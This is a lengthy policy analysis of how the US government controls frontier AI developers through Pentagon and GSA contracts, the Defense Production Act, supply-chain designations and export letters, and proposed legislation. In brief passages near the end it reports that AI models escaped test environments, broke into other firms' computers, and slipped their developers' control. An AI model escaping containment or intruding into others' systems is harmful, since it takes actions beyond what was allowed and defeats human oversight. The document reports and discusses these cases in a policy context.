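On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy, issued as a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memorandum did not include the wording, which a commentary on LexBlog described as not yet public.

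A clause of this kind lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. It also largely leaves the government to interpret the law, because the government acts first and the vendor can object only afterwards. Hegseth went further and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so that a model trained to refuse certain lawful requests would also be unwelcome.

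Hegseth's memorandum also told programme managers to insist on modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its own product without the main contractor's help. If they succeed, replacing a model becomes cheaper, which lowers k in the earlier test and makes the threat to drop a vendor more believable.

Under the other instruction, a primary criterion for buying models was whether vendors could deliver their latest ones within 30 days of public release. The Air Force and Lincoln Laboratory had written a 300-page plan of what they wanted from SAGE before the network existed, whereas Hegseth asked for whatever the companies had just put on the market. This leaves the Pentagon almost no time to request changes, or even to test a model thoroughly. He accepted that risk openly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect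 alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as intended. The memorandum also lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. The Pentagon was thus loosening one of the few conditions of sale that it controlled completely.

### What the companies signed

OpenAI is the company whose acceptance is best documented. It reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic for refusing similar terms, and published the main passages the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". Limits follow on three uses:

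- The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- It may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the existing surveillance laws.
- It may not be used for domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws permit.

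All three limits refer to rules that already bind the government, some of which the Pentagon can rewrite itself. OpenAI says that the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. Tillipman found limited support for this in the published passages, which give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for the other authorities. She still thinks the limits have some force, because OpenAI could claim that the Pentagon had broken a contract, whereas it could hardly go to court over a violation of other people's constitutional rights.

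The agreement also has safeguards that don't depend on how anyone interprets the law. OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers rather than on drones or other devices in the field, where it says they could power fully autonomous weapons. It keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that check how customers use the models. Its security-cleared engineers work with the government, and the company says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms.

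The published text does not make clear what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If he was right, the Pentagon's ability to buy elsewhere puts pressure on OpenAI's technical safeguards, whatever the contract allows.

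On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that a model turns up during another task. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. The Pentagon's business was probably a tiny part of OpenAI's sales, so even a small boycott could cost the company more than the agreement brought in. In this case, private customers and staff seem to have changed a military contract within days.

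Less is public about the other companies. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a plan Hegseth announced at SpaceX to bring xAI's Grok models onto both classified and unclassified networks. News of a classified deal with Google followed in late April. By 10 May the Washington Examiner had run a headline about Pentagon deals with six top AI companies for classified work. OpenAI had asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but that does not establish that the others received them or kept comparable technical controls. Toh and Mullins write only that the new deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

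These agreements are the best evidence that a small customer can obtain broad rights of use, but they do not show how much of that was due to its purchases. OpenAI signed on the day the government set out to exclude a competitor from far more than one contract, and any company negotiating afterwards had that example in mind. OpenAI gave other motives, including support for the armed forces and a wish to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies.

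### The civilian government's attempt

GSA tried to obtain similar rights for civilian agencies through a standard contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on 6 March, would have required vendors to grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the systems from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) noted that this would affect filters and other safeguards that act while a model is answering.

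Vendors objected strongly, and in June GSA withdrew both provisions. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the revised licence covered only the work defined in each contract or order, and only commercially available features of the product. A company could therefore sell the government roughly what it sold other customers.

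GSA adopted the clause at the end of September through a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking. GSA says rulemaking will follow. The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists several changes since June, but not the return of the "any lawful" licence. The clause does override a vendor's terms of service wherever the two conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026).

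The government got OpenAI to agree to "all lawful purposes" in a few days of private talks, but dropped a similar demand after about four weeks of public comment on GSA's first draft. One explanation is that GSA's draft would have been harder to comply with. It would have applied to ordinary commercial products and to companies that only resold them, whereas OpenAI was negotiating over one classified service that its own staff could monitor.

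Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the clause's first draft, the company would have had to vouch for the conduct of the AI provider whose model it used, even though it had accepted that provider's terms by clicking a button and could not negotiate them. A buyer can pass terms down a supply chain only if the company in the middle has some leverage over its own supplier.

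The final clause deals with this problem by applying to subcontractors only if they handle government data. An executive at the chipmaker Nvidia had argued for such a rule during the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The rule is sensible for protecting data, but a company that trains a model and never handles government data may not be covered at all.

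### What the state gives up to attract vendors

There is a longer-standing argument that the government should make its contracts more like commercial ones. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis by a US military lawyer, starts from the fact that private industry pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses. Bowne surveyed decision-makers at AI firms, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their views. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its purchasing rules. They preferred contracts that were quick to award, open to negotiation and easy to revise during the work, and they disliked fixed requirements and regulations unknown in the commercial market.

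Bowne concludes that the Pentagon should compete for suppliers by becoming what he calls an optimal buyer, mainly through wider use of other transaction agreements. The thesis draws on social exchange theory, as does Emerson's work on dependence. Its premise is nearly the reverse of the Cold War arrangement, since the firms have alternatives and the buyer must give them reasons to sell to it. Firms naturally tell a researcher they want easier terms, so the survey is better evidence of what attracts them than of what the state needs. Bowne also finished the thesis in February 2023, well before the disputes over usage policies.

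Much of the control described in the previous section came from rules that flexible contracts leave out. The law that made contractors certify their costs does not apply to commercial products. Under an other transaction agreement, the Pentagon can order changes to the work only if it has negotiated that right. These agreements also fall outside the statute that governs disputes under ordinary contracts, which usually makes a contractor keep working while the two sides argue about money. Tillipman adds that the commercial routes make it harder for agencies to secure audit rights, data protection and safeguards against becoming locked in to one vendor.

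Some of this loss is minor, since detailed cost audits matter less when several companies compete and the Pentagon does not need to finance an AI company's research. Giving up the power to specify the product is more serious. A buyer that wants only what is commercially available has no reason to ask for a different design, and these contracts usually give it no right to one.

### Whether the terms hold

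Tillipman's main objection is that the country is making policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons through private bargains, a practice she calls "regulation by contract". A contract binds only its parties, so OpenAI's promises to the Pentagon do not bind Google or cover the copies of OpenAI's models that other customers use. She argues that enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a vendor can maintain after deployment. A company whose model runs inside somebody else's product may have few such controls. If it learns of a violation, it may wait months or years for a hearing, and terminating the contract would not undo what had already happened.

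The parties can also change the terms without a vote or a public hearing. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended theirs within three days, and the public knew because OpenAI chose to publish the new wording, which Altman announced on social media. Contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

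Defenders of contracts can reply that a customer needs control only over its own copy, since the Pentagon has no reason to care what Claude or ChatGPT will do for a bank. They can add that the quick amendment closed a gap in the surveillance terms that Congress might have taken years to address. Technical controls can also stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a statute cannot do by itself.

OpenAI can update its classifiers, which helps the vendor more than the state. A use that the contract permits might suddenly stop working, and the Pentagon would then have to argue about which term prevails. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) proposes that governments avoid this by using open-weight models. A government that has its own copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot withdraw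 it or add a filter.

Open weights would secure the state's right of use better than any contract clause. But they would not give the state a say in how the developer makes the next model, and the state would have to run and safeguard the current one itself. Grogan himself notes that the leading open models come mainly from Chinese institutions, which makes them awkward for the Pentagon. They also trail the best closed models by some months, while Hegseth wants the newest model within 30 days.

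### Permission to use and a say in development

Contracts have worked best for securing permission to use models. Several vendors are now on classified networks, so the Pentagon can pick the one whose conditions suit it, and the district court that ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 left it free to do so. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the ruling as allowing a customer to reject a vendor's terms but not to punish the vendor for refusing the customer's.

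Even GSA's first draft, the most demanding version, stated that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter the weights. The June draft added that vendors need not disclose weights, source code or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The training requirement in the final clause concerns factual accuracy. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it gives accurate and objective answers. The June draft would have required them to "ensure" that models met GSA's principles of unbiased AI. The Pentagon's contracting-policy office issued guidance on similar themes in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A vendor could probably meet much of this by giving the government's version separate instructions.

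The state has obtained some safety testing rights, but only as a user. GSA may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and may suspend its own use of the model at any time. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards. These rights help an agency decide whether to keep a product. But the tests concern systems that the government is buying, and a bad result does not let the government stop the company from selling the same model to everyone else.

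The first GSA draft came closest to affecting the release of new models. It would have required vendors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version before withdrawing the old one. An agency could have used that time to prepare for the change or look for another supplier, but the company could still have gone ahead with the release.

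## The view that the state's real power lies outside its purchases

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Besides the loss of a contract, officials threatened two measures that did not depend on how much the Pentagon was spending. They said they might declare the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to use its software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

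These threats make sense if a government is always more than a customer. A bank that provides 0.15 per cent of a supplier's revenue can withdraw that revenue and do little else. A government can also compel a firm to deliver, forbid it to export, exclude it from other companies' government work and demand its records, even if it buys nothing from the firm. In the test set out earlier, these powers are all part of h.

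The best evidence for this view is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The government could not have achieved the same result by cancelling a contract. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the practical effect a global kill switch.

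The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, offers a political justification, mainly for the power to exclude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the President and the public. The institute told a federal appeals court that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it does not intend sabotage.

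How much leverage these powers give depends on what the law lets officials order.

### The Defense Production Act

Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) distinguishes the two powers of compulsion in Title I of the act, both in 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a).

The President can require a firm to perform government orders before anyone else's if he considers them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The government regularly uses such priority orders, including for software and IT services. An AI company that received one would have to process the government's requests first, but on the same model its other customers use.

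The President can also require any firm he finds capable to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War, and to redirect vaccines and medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that officials had otherwise barely used it since Korea. The courts have therefore had little chance to decide how far it extends.

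The President's own judgement is enough to trigger either power. A firm that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, punishable under the act by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, expects that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. The act shields a firm that complies from damages claims by customers whose orders it had to delay.

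Title VII lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in an executive order to make AI companies report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Republicans called even these reporting requirements overreach, and President Trump's administration later rescinded the order.

The original act also let the government requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, but not always on time, and the act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

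As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December. A stopgap spending law extended it from 30 September (Congressional Record, GovInfo), and the President signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Four provisions have no expiry date, including the shield against damages claims and the President's authority to block foreign takeovers, but the powers to compel do expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). Officials still use the act, and in October Trump invoked it to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

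### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon notified Anthropic of its supply-chain risk designation in two letters dated 3 March 2026, each relying on a different statute. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) explains both legal routes.

Section 3252 of title 10 is a Pentagon power that covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, so as to spy on it or disrupt its operation. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is available to every executive agency and covers information technology more widely. Its definition refers to "any person" instead of an adversary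 and adds data extraction to the harms.

The difference in wording matters for an American company because section 3252 requires officials to connect the vendor with an adversary, while under section 4713 the vendor itself may be the danger. But both definitions describe tampering with a product, and Anthropic was penalised for insisting on two conditions of sale. The America First Policy Institute's argument that a vendor can pose a risk without sabotage therefore needs a generous reading of either law. It has a better chance under section 4713, where a vendor that can switch off or restrict its own model might count as a person able to deny the government its use. A district court set aside the designation under section 3252 in August 2026. In the separate case under section 4713, the federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's action while it considered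 the challenge, without addressing the merits.

Sections 3252 and 4713 both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 normally gives the company notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can postpone this for urgent national security reasons. A company challenges a section 4713 decision directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, whereas Anthropic took its section 3252 case to a district court.

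The designation restricts less than Hegseth did when he announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Under questioning in the section 3252 case, the Justice Department conceded that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon contract. Contractors could keep using Claude in their commercial business and in work for other agencies. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon barred this by some other means.

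So the statute itself put only a small part of Anthropic's revenue at risk. Much of the multibillion-dollar loss the company feared would have come from contractors and other customers who believed the announcement or did not want to test how far it applied.

### Export control by letter

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing a list of items that need a licence. Adding an item can take a long time, because the department normally has to propose a rule and consider comments. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can avoid this delay by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named export immediately. The company may apply for a licence but must stop that export until it gets one. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

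Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce gave for its letter to Anthropic. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, is unacceptable. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

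Neither ground fits the letter well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gives the military-intelligence finding some factual basis. But the letter covered every foreign person in every country, and the firm knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on a rule about a short list of countries.

A company has fewer ways to fight such a letter than to fight a supply-chain designation. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Wilful violations of the Act carry up to 20 years in prison. These rules help explain why a company might switch off a model first and dispute the letter afterwards.

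### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

All of this assumes Anthropic was exporting something. When a user abroad types a prompt, a computer runs the model and sends back an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control in this exchange: the model's weights, the dangerous content in its answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights are the easiest case for export controls, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration added weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country,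 known as a "deemed export".

The answers might themselves count as technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter named the two models but no particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

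That leaves access, which is what the letter restricted in practice. The essay's main argument is about the word "release". When Commerce revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one either, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Someone who chats with a model does not see its weights, architecture or source code.

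Commerce had taken much the same position on cloud software. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treat remote use of software as outside export control so long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Industry has relied on these opinions widely, and they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in the law, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export control to remote use.

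Commerce's best answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough access to a model amounts to having a copy, using a model becomes harder to distinguish from receiving it.

The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. With effort, someone can recover the source code a programmer wrote from the object code a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of extraction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make offering a chat service one. The comparison is helpful for foreigners living in the United States but less helpful for users abroad,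 because the exclusion concerns releases on American soil. For users abroad, the stronger argument is that only the chat service's answers cross the border.

Other legal routes also have problems. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions law can reach services as well as objects. But the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. Anthropic could also try to invoke an exception in the export regulations for software that is already widely available.

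The argument against treating remote access as an export looks stronger, at least under the regulations as they stood in June. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes a related rule of 15 November 2026, which restricts the use of advanced American chips and servers through data centres in third countries. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, presents China as the target. The announcement concerns computing hardware and does not mention AI models.

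Even if Commerce lost the argument over access, its control of weights would remain a serious threat. An AI company might lose months of work if its foreign researchers could not work with its newest model. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule could also exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Chips, power, land and visas

A state can also influence AI companies by controlling access to things they need. Export licences for chips determine in which countries a company may build or rent large data centres. At home, the US government could in principle use its allocation power under the Defense Production Act to send scarce chips to one company before another, much as it once divided copper between military and civilian factories. It also issues work visas and can lease federal land. State and local governments hold much of the authority over building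 permits and electricity supply, so Washington cannot use these as freely as export licences.

Companies cannot easily replace most of these inputs, so in Emerson's terms they depend on whoever grants permission. An official who controls the supply of chips decides how much a company can train, but has no obvious way to decide what the resulting model will be like.

### What each power can order

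| Power | Kind of order | What the company must do | How close it comes to the model's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order, Defense Production Act | Deliver | Serve the government before other customers | The government gets the existing product |
| Compelled contract or allocation, same act | Deliver | Accept a contract, or supply on the government's conditions | Might remove usage limits; retraining is doubtful |
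| Information gathering, same act | Tell | Report and hand over records | Officials can learn how the company trained and tested a model |
| Section 3252 | Stay out | Keep its product out of covered Pentagon systems | The company may change the product to get back in |
| Section 4713 | Stay out | Keep its product out of an agency's covered technology | The same |
| "Is informed" letter | Stop | Halt a named export until it has a licence | The company may change the product to get a licence |

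None of these powers clearly includes the authority to write down what the state wants and have somebody build it, which the Air Force had when it issued its 300-page plan for SAGE.

The government can use an order to stop as leverage by offering to lift it in exchange for a change. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in the safeguards of one model, Fable 5, or withdraw it, and turned to export control only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. By Sacks's account, officials used export controls to seek a change in a product that was also on sale to Americans.

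Commerce could make such bargaining more systematic. Mayer Brown suggests that, once officials have identified which technical features worry them, they could publish a control on any model with those features. Developers would then have a reason to build models that stay below the threshold. But such a control would only limit what developers build, whereas a Cold War buyer could also demand a capability that nobody had yet built.

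CyberScoop reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a bill that would let a federal agency order AI companies to build in a way to shut down their systems. There would be little need for the bill if officials could already give that order, so the two seem to think that existing law does not grant this power over design.

### Could the Defense Production Act change a model?

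The compulsion powers in Title I are the most likely exception, though that depends on what the government demands. Hegseth might have wanted the existing Claude without the contract terms that banned its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or he might have wanted Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer refused such tasks. Rozenshtein thought the first demand was more likely. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) described the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture.

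If the demand concerns only the usage limits, the government can argue that it is asking for the same product, because the weights and capabilities stay the same. The allocation power also expressly covers the conditions on which a firm supplies a service. Anthropic can reply that its usage policy is part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version of Claude without the two limits. Commerce's regulations also allow a firm to refuse a priority order if the buyer will not accept the firm's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".

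That protection is weak, because Commerce can direct the firm to accept the order anyway. Anthropic's conduct supports both sides. By selling the Pentagon models under looser terms than other customers get, the company showed that it can change its terms and keep operating. But it had kept the two limits since it first entered the defence market. Bullock thinks neither side has "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, which seems right for usage limits.

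Retraining is harder to justify. The government can argue that the act covers it, since the act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that a firm may have to accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulations let a firm refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The Supreme Court recently struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs under the major questions doctrine, which makes judges sceptical when officials claim vast powers on the basis of vague wording.

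The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it was asking for. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act explicitly grants powers of compulsion. The government would therefore start from a better position against an AI company than it had against Apple.

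Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, so forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic decisions about what to show people are protected speech. Several justices doubted how far this protection extends, and no court has settled whether it covers training a model.

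These two demands are more closely linked in practice than in law. A model that has learned to refuse certain tasks may keep refusing them after the contract changes, so the government could win the dispute over terms and still not have a model that does those tasks. It would then need an order requiring the firm to retrain the model, and its legal case for that is weaker.

Even under a valid order, Anthropic's engineers would still have to do the work, and officials would have trouble telling whether poor results came from a lack of effort or from the difficulty of the task. By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the act, according to Lawfare, so no court had to decide the legal questions.

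### Blunt powers in the hands of an angry customer

Critics object that the government can use these powers to punish a company for disagreeing with it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that Congress did not pass the Defense Production Act to give the administration tools "to extort American companies". Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute said that blacklisting one firm shows many others what the government is willing to do. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), her colleague Grabow blames both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool of economic policy.

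The handling of the June letter supports the complaint. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he had already banned. No statute defines how dangerous a model must be before Commerce may act. Officials who dislike a company can therefore be stricter with it than with its competitors, and a court would have no legal standard for comparing the cases.

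The threats were also hard to reconcile. In February Hegseth was prepared to call Anthropic either a danger to military systems or so essential that the government had to compel it to supply the military. A defender could answer that a supplier may be both while the armed forces still depend on it and need months to replace it. Hegseth did allow up to six months for the change.

Defenders of these powers also reply, more generally, that courts can correct abuses. Thayer thinks the district court got the Anthropic case wrong, but he agrees that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". Sacks's account counters the charge of bluntness, since he describes the June letter as a last resort after the company had declined a narrower remedy. An elected government also has to account for its choices to voters, whereas a company's directors answer to its owners.

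Judicial review limits the state's leverage but works too slowly to remove it. On the lowest reading of Anthropic's own estimate, the February measures would have cost it $2 billion in sales over the last ten months of 2026. If those losses had been spread evenly and every customer had returned as soon as a judge intervened, a single month would still have cost Anthropic $200 million, twice the annual value of the July 2025 agreement.

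The government may not need to give an order. Baker observed that "the availability of potential authority" is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation. An official can threaten a company with a power that might not survive in court, and the company has to weigh the risks of challenging it. This makes the powers more useful to the state than one would expect from their legal text, and is also why critics want Congress to define them more tightly. A bill to renew the Defense Production Act for five years would add conditions for using Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

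Amodei wants the government to have a similar power, though with more safeguards. In an essay published days before the June letter, he argued that the government should be able to block the release of a frontier model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, provided the law protects companies from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

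## The view that only legislation can replace a sole buyer's control

Two days after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected to the order that evening, but said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

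Supporters of legislation think the government buys too little AI to control developers as the Pentagon controlled aircraft makers, and that its use of emergency powers is too improvised to restore that control. They want laws that impose duties on every developer, whoever its customers are.

### What contracts and emergency orders miss

Some of the risks from AI models arise before a government can buy them. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of campaign groups, who complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. An unreleased model has no customers, so even a government that bought half of a company's output would have no contract covering it. The signatories welcomed the companies' voluntary promises of openness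 but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

A model can also harm people who have no dealings with its developer. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies set their own rules even though their models have escaped from test environments and broken into other firms' computers. The Pentagon could write a contract to protect its own networks from such a model, but not those of a hospital or a rival company.

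The June order is the main evidence that emergency powers are a poor substitute. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others. No federal statute specified which test results should stop a release. The government acted only after the model was on sale, and the company says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, which is largely unsympathetic to the company, calls the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious".

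Tillipman's criticism of "regulation by contract" also supports this view, on different grounds. She argues that statutes offer public deliberation, democratic accountability and durability, which private agreements were never designed to provide, and that Congress and the courts should settle the questions that the Pentagon and AI companies now try to settle by contract. But she is mainly concerned with how the government uses AI for surveillance, intelligence and choosing targets. A law requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic risks would leave most of those questions unsettled.

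### The law that Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2026) set out its preferred law in the Advanced AI Framework. The law would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and regularly submit to review by an independent evaluator, which could publish its criticisms.

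The framework includes several ways to block a model and several safeguards against misuse of that power. For instance, an agency might have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty, or might have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger.

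That last safeguard would make the agency much weaker than a Cold War buyer. The Air Force could reject a design because its engineers distrusted it or because it preferred another. But it was choosing what to buy with public money, and a company it turned down could still try to sell the design elsewhere. A regulator that blocks a model prevents the company from selling it to anyone, so there is a stronger case for making the regulator give reasons and answer to a judge.

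### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

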